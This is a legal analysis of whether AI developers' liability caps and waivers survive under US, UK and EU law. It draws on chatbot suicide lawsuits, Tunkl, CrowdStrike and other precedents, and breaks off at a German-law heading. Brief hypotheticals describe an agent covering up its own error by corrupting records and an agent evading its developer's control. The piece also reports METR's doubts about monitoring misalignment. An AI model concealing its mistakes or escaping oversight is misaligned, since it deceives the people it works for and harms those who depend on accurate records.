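Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had coached him and offered to help write a suicide note. They brought a wrongful-death claim for themselves and a survival claim for his estate.

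In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that it had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. The company also relied on its terms of use. In passages quoted by PC Gamer, it pointed out that users must follow policies forbidding the use of ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the answer also cited limited liability. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

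The argument that Adam broke the rules looks weak as a complete defence. Misuse generally protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and a company that forbids a particular use has foreseen it. Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The breach might support an argument that Adam was partly at fault, but OpenAI could make that argument without any contract.

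The limitation of liability would matter more if it applied, because the cap in OpenAI's current consumer terms would limit the estate's recovery to about $160, assuming that Adam paid $20 a month for the eight months he used ChatGPT. To apply the cap, OpenAI would have to hold Adam, who died at 16, to a contract that his parents may be able to cancel. To limit the parents' own claim, it would also need a court to extend *Madison* from a release of negligence to a cap on damages.

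No court is known to have ruled on any of this. Raine's case is one of the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

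## Waivers of ordinary negligence and product defects in US law

American courts often enforce a waiver if the customer accepted the terms and the developer's carelessness was only ordinary negligence. The exceptions depend on what the company sells, how one-sided the contract is and whether anyone was physically hurt.

### Why courts enforce waivers

Courts that enforce waivers do so mainly because a waiver lets people decide for themselves who should bear a risk. Even in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the best-known American decision against a waiver, the California Supreme Court accepted that no public policy opposes a voluntary deal in which one side agrees, for payment, to bear a risk that the law would otherwise have placed on the other.

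Another argument for enforcing waivers concerns price. A developer charges the same for a request whether it comes from a pizza shop or a hospital records system, and often can't tell which. The customer knows what a failure would cost and can keep backups, buy insurance or give the job to a person. If the developer had to cover everyone's losses, it would raise prices for everyone, and the pizza shop would help pay for the hospital's risks.

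This assumes that customers can estimate the risk they are taking. An oil company knows that wells sometimes blow out, but a subscriber paying $20 a month can hardly estimate the chance that an agent will do something its developer failed to foresee.

A few states are stricter. Virginia and Louisiana, for example, refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for personal injury.

### Services the public depends on

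Hugo Tunkl was in great pain and under sedation when he entered the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles in June 1956. To be admitted, he had to sign a release giving up any claim for negligence by the hospital's employees. He later sued over the negligence of two doctors. A jury found that the release bound him, but the California Supreme Court held that it was invalid.

The court relied on section 1668 of the Civil Code, which forbids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. The section doesn't mention ordinary negligence on its own, and California judges had disagreed for decades about whether it was covered. But they had agreed that a waiver was invalid if it involved "the public interest". The court listed six characteristics of contracts that involve the public interest. A contract needs only some of them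 to qualify, and the hospital's had all six.

| Factor | Consumer's AI assistant | Business's API access |
|---|---|---|
| The business is suitable for public regulation | Yes, and California already regulates the largest developers | Yes, for the same reason |
| The service is very important to the public, and a necessity for some | Important, but few people strictly need it | Perhaps vital to the customer's business, which is not the same thing |
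| The company serves any member of the public | Yes | Largely, since small businesses can sign up online |
| The company has a decisive bargaining advantage | Yes | Over a start-up, but less so over a customer paying $3 million a year |
| The contract is standard, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence | Yes | Standard at first, but a large customer may negotiate |
| The customer's person or property is under the company's control | Hardly, for a chatbot, but arguably for an agent | Partly, although the customer usually sets the agent's permissions |

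The consumer's weakest argument against a waiver is that the service is a necessity. California courts have enforced waivers after accidents at a YMCA swimming pool and on a ski lift, because people can live without either. Most people can live without an AI assistant too, though that may not be true of a blind person who relies on one to deal with their post. In some older cases that are more helpful to consumers, California courts refused to enforce waivers by a telegraph company and by a bank that put one on the form customers used to stop a cheque. Those businesses handled other people's messages and money, as personal AI agents now do.

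Competition between developers does little to protect consumers. A subscriber can switch, but nearly all the terms Narayanan studied limit liability. A more expensive subscription may raise the cap, but only because the cap equals a year's fees, so a subscriber would have to pay $1,000 a year to be able to recover up to that amount.

Agents differ from chatbots most in how much control the user gives up. Someone who gives an agent access to their email and bank account is closer to the position of the patient on the operating table, although the developer would cite its "sole risk" clause.

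The university argued that the law should excuse a research hospital because it works in areas where the standard of care is still unsettled, and AI developers might well repeat this argument. The California Supreme Court answered that patients would still have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would reflect the experimental nature of the treatment. The court also refused to give charity patients less protection than paying ones, which would help people who use a free chatbot.

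No court seems to have applied these factors to a general-purpose AI service. A consumer whose AI agent wiped their files would have a respectable argument. The argument would be weaker for a consumer who followed a chatbot's bad advice, and weaker still for most businesses.

### An oil-well blowout

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Caza Drilling (California), Inc. v. Teg Oil & Gas U.S.A., Inc* (2006) is a discouraging precedent for business customers. TEG, a small oil company, hired CAZA to drill a well in Castaic, California. A few days after drilling began, a blowout killed a CAZA worker, injured others and destroyed the well. TEG said the crew had pulled the drilling equipment out of the hole too fast and then failed to close the blowout preventer. When CAZA sued over unpaid bills of about $118,000, TEG and its parent company claimed for the well, the clean-up and the damage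 to their business.

Under the standard industry form the two companies had signed, TEG was responsible for its own equipment, the hole and pollution from a blowout, whatever the cause, and neither company could claim consequential losses from the other. The court ruled for CAZA without deciding whether the crew had been negligent, because the contract left these losses with TEG either way.

The judges found it hard to imagine a contract between roughly equal businesses that would meet more than one or two of the *Tunkl* factors. They cited a case in which a McDonnell Douglas rocket failed to put a communications satellite into the right orbit, and the satellite was a total loss. That court upheld the manufacturer's limits on liability because only a few large organisations needed to launch satellites.

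TEG argued that it was small, with a parent company worth just $3 million to $4 million on the stock market, and that CAZA had the only suitable rig available. The court blamed TEG's predicament on its failure to plan ahead. It also noted that TEG had negotiated two changes to the form, including $10 million of extra insurance. CAZA's area manager said that the company would have accepted more of the risk for a "dramatically increased" price, though TEG's former president said nobody had mentioned this at the time.

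A deployer could point to two differences. CAZA worked only for oil field operators, while AI developers sell API access to almost anyone. More importantly, the drilling contract put the work under TEG's "direction, supervision and control". A deployer can restrict what an agent can access, but it has no say in how the developer trains or tests the model.

The wording of a waiver can also matter. The California Court of Appeal repeated a rule that a general limit on liability that doesn't mention negligence protects a company only against claims of "passive" negligence, such as failing to notice a hazard. The rule did not help TEG, because its contract named every kind of negligence. Training and releasing a faulty agent looks active, so a customer of OpenAI, whose limit on liability doesn't mention negligence, has an argument that a customer of Anthropic lacks. Neither customer is likely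 to win by arguing that the terms were hidden in small print. Daily Journal's *The hidden danger in fine print liability releases* explains that a release ordinarily has to be in larger and bolder type than the rest of the agreement, and developers commonly put theirs in capitals.

The judges also described CAZA's protection as a limit on liability, not a complete exemption. Developers would make the same argument for a $240 cap. That argument became riskier in 2025, when the California Supreme Court refused to let companies limit damages for wilful injury. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, the court called the CAZA case "largely distinguishable" but disapproved part of it. The appeal judges' reasoning about ordinary negligence between businesses seems to remain valid.

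### Unconscionability

A customer whose public-interest argument fails can still argue that the contract is unconscionable, whatever kind of service it covers. The customer must show that the company obtained agreement unfairly, either through oppression, where the customer had no real chance to negotiate, or through surprise, where the company hid the term. The term itself must also have been unreasonably one-sided when the parties made the contract, and a disappointing bargain isn't enough. A judge who agrees can strike out the whole contract, remove the clause or narrow it.

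Businesses occasionally persuade courts not to enforce such terms. In *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), a farming company that was new to growing tomatoes had bought sorting equipment from a much larger manufacturer, and the equipment couldn't cope with the crop. A California appeal court refused to enforce the manufacturer's warranty disclaimer and its exclusion of consequential damages. The judges were particularly suspicious of contracts that shift a risk from the only party able to avoid it to one that can't. A small deployer that accepted standard terms online could make a similar argument about a defect in a model's training.

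A subscriber's case depends on whether a year's fees was a fair limit on liability when they signed up. The limit looks fair, even generous, if the worst likely failure was a wrong answer or an afternoon without service. It looks much less fair if the developer was selling an agent that could spend the subscriber's money and the developer had already seen similar agents misbehave.

Section 2-719(3) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, lets sellers exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable. If consumer goods injure someone, the exclusion is "prima facie unconscionable", meaning that a court presumes it is unfair and the seller has to justify it. This presumption does not apply to commercial losses. In one case that the California Court of Appeal cited, a company that had mislabelled grass seed successfully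 relied on its exclusion.

If the presumption applied in a case like Raine's, OpenAI would find it very hard to justify a cap of about $160 on what it owes for a death. But the code covers goods, which are movable things. Courts have often treated boxed software as goods, but they are less willing to do so for software that customers use over the internet. The presumption also doesn't help someone who has only lost money.

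### Injuries from defective products

Product law has a simpler rule, which began with *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed, and the car hit a wall and injured her. Small print in the contract limited the warranty to replacing faulty parts. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit, partly because the large American car makers all used the same warranty, so buyers couldn't get better terms elsewhere. Helen could recover even though she hadn't signed the contract.

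Courts later made sellers strictly liable in tort for injuries from defective products, whatever the contract says about warranties. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, disclaimers and waivers "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products-liability claims" for harm to people from new products. The claimant doesn't have to show that the service was essential or the contract unconscionable. The rule covers injury to people, not lost money, and the *Restatement* leaves open whether well-informed buyers with real bargaining power could agree to different terms.

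In most states, a gym can require its members to waive claims for its negligence, but the treadmill's manufacturer cannot use a waiver to avoid claims for injuries caused by a defect. One justification is that members can see how the gym is run but can't see a crack inside a motor. By this reasoning, an AI developer is more like the treadmill manufacturer, because customers can't inspect a model's training.

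### Whether AI is a product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to a ruling that AI is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her son died by suicide. The defendants argued that the chatbot app was a service, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product liability claims.

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the court agreed that the app was a product, whereas Mondaq's account of the ruling treated the question as unsettled. Conway's position was between the two. She treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The app's failure to check users' ages was a matter of design, while its characters' statements about suicide were content. Conway reasoned, however, that the design had made the harmful conversations possible.

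Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats the decision as a sign that courts are extending to AI an approach they had already used for social media. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* is more sceptical and suggests that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants false hope. The parties settled before any appeal court could review the ruling, so other judges are free to ignore it. Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, so people with claims against it may recover little even if its waivers are unenforceable.

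Later cases have not settled the point. In April 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit that includes a strict liability claim. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the decision concerned overlap with a state case and did not address whether ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product". The closest state ruling in California favours developers, because the court that heard the Meta and YouTube case would not extend product liability to social media, though SCOCAblog argues that it should have.

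A First Amendment defence could defeat many claims before a court considered any waiver. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and would probably block most tort claims, including negligence. Judge Conway, however, was "not prepared to hold" so early in the case that the output was speech.

Both the free-speech argument and the distinction between design and content work better for chatbots than for agents. A chatbot does harm through what it tells people. An agent that deletes a patient's medication record has not expressed an idea, and a claim about the deletion looks much more like a claim about faulty steering in a car. The developer could still argue that it supplies a service rather than a product, since it runs the model on its own machines and can change it at any time.

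*Garcia* also matters to a developer whose model reaches the public through another company's product. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* discusses whether a supplier such as Google can be liable as a component maker, and concludes that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. The developer in the hospital case is in a position similar to Google's.

### The deployer and the subscribers

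A court would probably enforce the liability cap against the deployer if the developer was only ordinarily negligent. The deployer still has $100 million after the accident, which makes it far larger than TEG, and a customer paying $3 million a year could have asked for better terms. The deployer's best argument, from the tomato case, is that only the developer could have prevented a fault in the model. A judge might well answer that the deployer could have kept backups. Product liability wouldn't help, because the deployer's loss is financial. The deployer would therefore recover at most $3 million, and perhaps less if the exclusion of lost profits holds.

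The subscribers have better arguments against the cap, but their underlying claim is weaker. Even if a court struck out the $240 limit because the assistant is an essential service, each subscriber would still have to prove negligence, and the economic loss rule might prevent them from recovering their lost $1,000 in tort. To avoid that rule, they would have to argue that a developer whose agent empties a bank account breaches a duty that exists apart from the contract. Otherwise they would have to sue in contract, where the "as is" terms leave few promises the developer could have broken. A court is also more likely to uphold the cap in a contract claim, because section 1668 allows companies to limit their liability for a pure breach of contract, as Horvitz & Levy note. Most likely, no subscriber would recover more than $240, and many would recover nothing.

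A physical injury would change this. Suppose the assistant had switched off a subscriber's carbon monoxide alarm and the subscriber had ended up in hospital. The economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle. If the court treated the assistant as a defective product, the developer could not use the cap against the injury claim, and the subscriber would not have to prove that the developer had tested it carelessly.

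## Gross negligence, wilful injury and breach of statute

Courts can refuse to enforce a liability cap if the developer behaved badly enough, even if they would enforce it against a claim for ordinary negligence. States differ on how bad the conduct has to be. California's rules matter most here because OpenAI and Anthropic generally choose its law for their American customers.

### Section 1668

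Section 1668 of California's Civil Code, unchanged since 1872, bars parties from contracting out of liability for fraud, wilful injury and violations of law.

A developer would commit fraud if, for example, it told a hospital software company that it had tested its agent on live records when it knew it hadn't. No liability cap would apply to the resulting claim, but the claim might still fail. Liu discusses a 2012 case, *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems*, in which a California appeal court accepted that a contract can't limit liability for fraud but rejected the fraud claim under the economic loss rule, because it was really a claim for breach of contract.

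"Violation of law" covers careless violations as well as deliberate ones. In *Klein v. Asgrow Seed Co.* (1966), a company sold tomato seed as an early-maturing variety although it knew late-maturing plants were mixed in, and the growers lost half a field. The company argued that its warranty limited damages to the price of the seed. The court disagreed and added that any such limit would have been void because state law prohibited false labels on seed. In 2024 another California court refused to let a landlord use a commercial tenant's waiver of lost profits to avoid liability for failing to disclose asbestos.

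Section 1668 doesn't mention gross negligence. California's highest court didn't decide whether a waiver could cover it until 2007.

### A drowning in Santa Barbara

Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with cerebral palsy and epilepsy, drowned in 2002 at a summer camp that the City of Santa Barbara ran for children with developmental disabilities. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for "any negligent act". The city knew that Katie often had seizures in water and had assigned a counsellor to watch her. About an hour before Katie drowned, the counsellor saw her have a mild seizure and sent a colleague to tell a supervisor, who said the message never arrived. When the counsellor heard nothing back, she let Katie swim. The counsellor then looked away for no more than 15 seconds and lost sight of her.

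In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that the form could not release the city from liability for gross negligence, and the parents' case went ahead. The city had pointed out that section 1668 of the Civil Code does not expressly forbid waivers of gross negligence, while another section, on railways and other carriers, does. The court replied that it had already gone beyond the wording of section 1668 when it struck down the hospital's release in *Tunkl*.

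For gross negligence, the court considered only how bad the conduct was and did not apply the *Tunkl* factors. A large business can therefore benefit from the rule as much as a child at a summer camp.

Gyms, racetracks and other businesses had warned the court that such a rule would ruin them. One group predicted that commercial health clubs would become "a thing of the past". The court noted that Washington, Massachusetts and Nebraska already had the same rule and that nobody had produced evidence of similar damage there. AI developers might well predict that the rule would keep useful agents off the market, and a court could ask them for evidence of that.

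*City of Santa Barbara* was about sport and recreation, and Plaintiff Magazine's *Pleading and proving gross negligence in light of City of Santa Barbara* advises lawyers on that basis. Liu took a broader view in 2025, describing waivers of gross negligence as "categorically unenforceable".

### A barbecue sauce in Vermont

New England Country Foods had sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's since 1999, and later hired VanLaw to make it. Their contract excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability at two years' revenue from the product. As the contract neared its end, VanLaw allegedly promised to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly. Trader Joe's dropped New England Country Foods, but VanLaw then couldn't reproduce the sauce.

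The Vermont company sued for $6 million in lost profits, plus punitive damages. A federal judge dismissed the case, reasoning that section 1668 forbids only complete exemptions from liability and that this contract merely limited damages. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether that was correct.

The court held that any limit on damages for wilful injury is void. Liu wrote that the legislature had not meant to let people negotiate "how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". It made no difference that two businesses had bargained over the terms. A $3 million cap is therefore void, just as a complete waiver would be. The ruling covers only wilful injury, but Liu relied on a more general principle that caps are invalid wherever full releases are. A court that followed this reasoning would also strike down a cap on damages for gross negligence.

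Under the ruling, a company can still limit its liability for a pure breach of contract, even if it broke the contract on purpose and for a bad reason. Section 1668 applies only if the company also violated a duty that exists independently of the contract.

This exception could defeat the deployer in the hospital case. Its $40 million loss is purely financial, so the economic loss rule may leave it with only a contract claim. Under Anthropic's business terms, the $3 million cap would then hold no matter how reckless the developer had been. Under OpenAI's, the deployer could point to the contract's own exception for gross negligence and argue that it applies to contract claims too. The contractual exception could therefore be worth $37 million to the deployer, even though California already refuses to enforce waivers of gross negligence in tort.

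The court assumed, without deciding, that the wrongs VanLaw had allegedly committed were "willful injury". The law firm Steptoe thinks any intentional wrong should obviously count, and finds it puzzling that the court didn't say so.

### New York and Florida

New York law is more favourable to suppliers. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), an alarm-monitoring company's dispatcher ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, apparently because of a misunderstanding about whether the system was in service. New York's highest court held that a supplier can't use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, whether through a full waiver or a cap at a nominal sum. But it defined gross negligence between businesses as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" and shows reckless indifference to other people's rights. It left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher's conduct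 met that definition.

The court also allowed a tort claim, even though the parties had a contract, because fire monitoring served a public interest and the failure had led to a sudden disaster, not just to a customer missing out on what it paid for. A deployer suing under New York law could make the same argument about an agent that wrecks hospital systems overnight.

For a customer with a tort claim, the two states might treat the same conduct quite differently:

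| What the developer did | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a check that careful companies run | Cap usually holds | Cap usually holds |
| Never tested the agent on live records | Cap fails if this was gross negligence | Cap probably holds, unless the omission showed reckless indifference |
| Watched the agent wipe records in trials and released it unchanged | Cap fails | Cap probably fails, unless it is too large to count as nominal |

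A cap of $3 million is hardly nominal, which gives the developer another argument in New York.

Florida has been more lenient still. In *L. Luria & Son v. Honeywell* (1984), a burglar alarm case, a Florida appeal court held that a contract limiting liability for negligence also covered gross negligence. The customer could pursue only a fraud claim. That case is over 40 years old, and such rules change. Pennsylvania courts once enforced a similar waiver in motor racing, but in 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a college use one to block a gross negligence claim by injured football players.

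A developer could rewrite its terms to choose Florida law, but this might not work against customers in California. California courts can disregard a choice of law that conflicts with a fundamental California policy if California has the greater interest in the dispute.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The closest precedent for an AI disaster is the faulty software update that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent its customers on 19 July 2024. The update crashed over eight million computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025). Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. Like an AI agent, CrowdStrike's software had extensive access to customers' machines, and one mistake by the supplier affected many of them at once.

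The Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company should owe Delta less than $10 million. That would be under 2% of Delta's loss. Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, CrowdStrike filed a federal suit the same day, asking for a ruling that it owed only what the contract allowed.

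CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled in the Georgia case in May 2025 that Delta could sue CrowdStrike for gross negligence. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had barely tested the update and had sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. Ellerbe found these allegations sufficient, and noted that CrowdStrike's own president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". Delta could also sue for computer trespass, because it said it had opted out of automatic updates. But Ellerbe dismissed fraud claims about statements made before the parties signed their 2022 contract, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

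The ruling partly favoured each side. Judge Ellerbe was unpersuaded by Delta's "general arguments" for recovering more than the contract allowed, and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* concludes that the cap will probably apply to any damages. However, a Georgia appeal court held in 1988 that a limit on liability for negligence doesn't limit liability for "wilful and wanton conduct". Delta's recovery may therefore depend on how careless it can prove CrowdStrike was. At this stage, the judge had to decide only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

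No trial has been reported. In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) told investors that the case was still in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. It also recorded $18.1 million in outage-related expenses, after insurance, for a single quarter. That is more than its lawyer thinks it could owe Delta in total, so an accident can be expensive even if the liability cap holds.

Like CrowdStrike, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has faced such a claim. In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss claims that Cloudflare had been negligent and grossly negligent in protecting API keys, the credentials that programs use to identify themselves.

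AI developers also change the models their customers rely on, sometimes for everyone at once. If an updated agent started wiping records, a customer's lawyers would probably begin by asking, as Delta's lawyers did, what tests the developer ran and why it didn't try the update on a few customers first.

### Whose intent counts

Suppose the agent in the hospital case made a small mistake and then corrupted the records to hide it, and its written reasoning shows that it planned to do so. A person who did this would have injured the hospitals wilfully. The deployer would want to treat the agent's intention as the developer's own, because then no cap could apply to a tort claim.

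This would probably fail because section 1668 concerns a person's "own" wrongs, and a company's state of mind comes from the people who run it. Comparing the agent to an employee might not help either. California forbids insurers to cover wilful wrongs, a rule that Liu treats as parallel to section 1668. But an employer can still insure itself against liability for an employee's wilful act if the employer did nothing wilful. A court could reason that the employer can cap that liability too.

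California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, helps claimants by removing one defence, but it doesn't invalidate liability caps. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously, so the developer couldn't use that defence against the hospitals. AB 316 expressly preserves other arguments, including that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, that something else caused the damage or that the deployer was partly at fault.

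The new duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes for releasing agents wouldn't remove the cap either. A developer that breached the duty would have been careless, and customers can often waive claims for ordinary carelessness. To recover more than the cap, customers need evidence about the people at the developer, especially what they knew.

### What the developer knew

Suppose tests had shown the agent corrupting a record in one task out of 10,000. If the hospitals run 20,000 tasks a day, the developer should expect two corrupted records every day. Tort law often treats people as intending a result if they know their actions are substantially certain to cause it, so the hospitals could argue that the developer injured them wilfully.

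Courts are wary of inferring intent from statistical knowledge that someone will be harmed. A company that builds a skyscraper knows that some worker will probably get hurt, but nobody thinks it intends the injury. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* therefore advises against treating such general knowledge as intent. Recklessness describes the developer's conduct better, or gross negligence if it had added safeguards that it wrongly expected to work. In California, a customer with a tort claim needs to prove only gross negligence to defeat the cap, so it may not have to prove intent.

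Testing also gives the developer a defence. A company that spent months testing a model can hardly have shown a "want of even scant care". The claimant would have to rely on the other definition of gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Taking some precautions does not always defeat such a claim. The City of Santa Barbara had given Katie her own counsellor, and the claim against it survived. But ordinary conduct depends partly on what other companies do. If every leading developer releases agents with known failures of this sort, it will be hard to prove that one of them departed from ordinary conduct, let alone that the departure was extreme.

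Outside assessments could supply some of the missing evidence. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged that the risk report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and it was not sure the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

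If a customer sued Anthropic over an accident in 2027, this review would be useful evidence that the company knew its methods might miss a dangerous model. A court can admit a document to show that a company received a warning, even if the rules of evidence exclude it as proof that the warning was correct.

METR's review would be much weaker evidence of gross negligence than a test in which an agent wiped records, because METR raised a general doubt about methods and agreed that the risk was probably low. Anthropic could also argue that a company that shows unpublished evidence to a critic is being more careful than one that doesn't. The withheld examples might matter more than the review, and a claimant could ask for them in discovery.

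METR's conclusion also depended on how capable the models were at the time. A developer that later released a much more capable model with the same safeguards would struggle to say that nobody had warned it.

### Broken safety policies and SB 53

Most leading developers publish safety policies. If a developer breaks its own policy, a claimant can use that as evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a company can promise more than reasonable care requires. If it did, a developer with a strict policy would be worse off than one with no policy.

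SB 53 makes some of these promises binding. It requires developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that skips a test its framework promised may have broken the law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because section 1668 covers even negligent violations of law, a deployer could argue that the cap is unenforceable and would not have to prove gross negligence. It could also argue that the statute imposes a duty independent of the contract, which it must show to avoid the exception for pure breaches of contract.

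No court is known to have accepted this argument, and it has several weak points. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the penalties are at most $1 million per violation. Customers would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the violation to support it. California law presumes negligence if a defendant broke a statute and the violation caused someone the statute was meant to protect the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

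A late incident report can't have caused the accident it describes, but skipping a test might have, if the test would have revealed the fault. Even then, the developer would argue that a statute about catastrophic risk isn't meant to protect a software company's profits. The oil company in the CAZA case tried to invoke section 1668 after its well blew out, and lost partly because it couldn't identify a violated law that would trigger the section.

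The hospital case is about as favourable to claimants as an accident could be. Patients and other strangers suffered $1.5 billion in injuries and property damage, which could exceed SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in property damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the agent had evaded its developer's control, and the developer had skipped a promised test for such evasion, a court could plausibly find that the violation led to the harm. In a smaller accident, such as an agent wiping one clinic's appointment list, the developer could argue that its framework did not require it to test for that kind of failure.

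## Exclusion clauses under UK and EU law

British and European courts mostly decide whether a liability cap holds by looking at who the customer is, what kind of harm they suffered and whether the term is fair, whereas American courts often look at how badly the developer behaved. The British and European tests come from statutes that apply to almost every trade, so a deployer in London doesn't have to convince a judge that an API is comparable to a hospital or a fire alarm.

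### Business customers in the UK

Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. It can do so for other losses only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies when a customer on the supplier's standard terms sues for breach of contract. The Act treats inadvertent and intentional breaches alike, so a customer doesn't need to prove gross negligence to defeat a cap.

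The supplier must prove that the term was reasonable, given what both sides knew or should have known when they made the contract. For a cap, the court looks in particular at how much money the supplier could expect to have available and whether it could have bought insurance. Both points count against a rich developer that caps a $40 million claim at $3 million.

English courts have enforced some caps on software suppliers' liability and rejected others. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software had overstated the district's population, so the council set its local tax too low and lost over £1 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 while carrying £50 million of insurance, and the courts refused to enforce the cap. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a limit of about £100,000, the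 price of the system, against a claim of £5.5 million. The two companies had similar bargaining power and had negotiated over the terms, and the judges thought experienced businesspeople could look after themselves. A deployer that accepted standard terms without negotiating is in a position like the council's, while one that negotiated a $3 million contract looks more like Watford.

The developer's best answer would be that its customers could all suffer losses at once. It could afford to pay one deployer $40 million, but if 1,000 deployers relied on the same model, a single fault could cost $40 billion, which insurers might not have covered. Courts must consider the developer's resources and insurance under the Act, so a cap could be easier to defend in a catastrophe than in an ordinary accident.

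The Act also weakens "sole risk" clauses. Agreeing to a term that excludes liability for negligence does not by itself mean that a customer has voluntarily accepted the risk. But a written agreement to arbitrate doesn't count as an exclusion, so the deployer might have to put all these arguments to an arbitrator.

International contracts are often exempt from the Act's reasonableness test. One exemption covers only contracts that transfer goods, so it probably doesn't apply to API access. The choice-of-law rules matter more. If English law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, the reasonableness test doesn't apply. If they chose foreign law instead, the Act overrides that choice only if one side seems to have imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the Act.

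### Consumers in the UK and the EU

Part 2 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars traders from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence. Other exclusions bind a consumer only if they are fair. The Act also requires anyone supplying a service to use reasonable care and skill. A trader can't exclude that duty, or cap its liability for breaching it below the price the consumer paid. A $240 cap exactly meets this minimum for a subscriber who has paid $20 a month for a year, but it would still have to be fair.

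An arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a British consumer claiming £5,000 or less, so a subscriber who lost $1,000 could go to court. They might have to sue alone, because England has no general equivalent of the American class action.

The British fairness test comes from the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, which covers consumer terms that nobody negotiated individually. As Pandit and colleagues summarise it, a term is unfair if it goes against good faith and causes a significant imbalance in rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz*, a 2013 mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice suggested asking whether a trader dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. A subscriber might well accept a $240 liability cap for an assistant that only answers questions, but would be less likely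 to accept it for one that can spend money from their bank account.

An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and the Court of Justice held in 2012 that national courts cannot rewrite it into a milder one. A developer that claims too much protection could therefore lose its whole liability cap in the EU, whereas an American court might only narrow it.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms of the AI services they studied are potentially unfair, and cite earlier research that reached a similar view of Google's general terms. No court is known to have applied the test to an AI developer's liability cap. "As is" disclaimers look even weaker than caps, because a 2019 EU directive requires digital services to have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect, unless the trader pointed out a specific shortcoming and the consumer expressly accepted it. The damages available depend on national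 law.

### German law on standard terms

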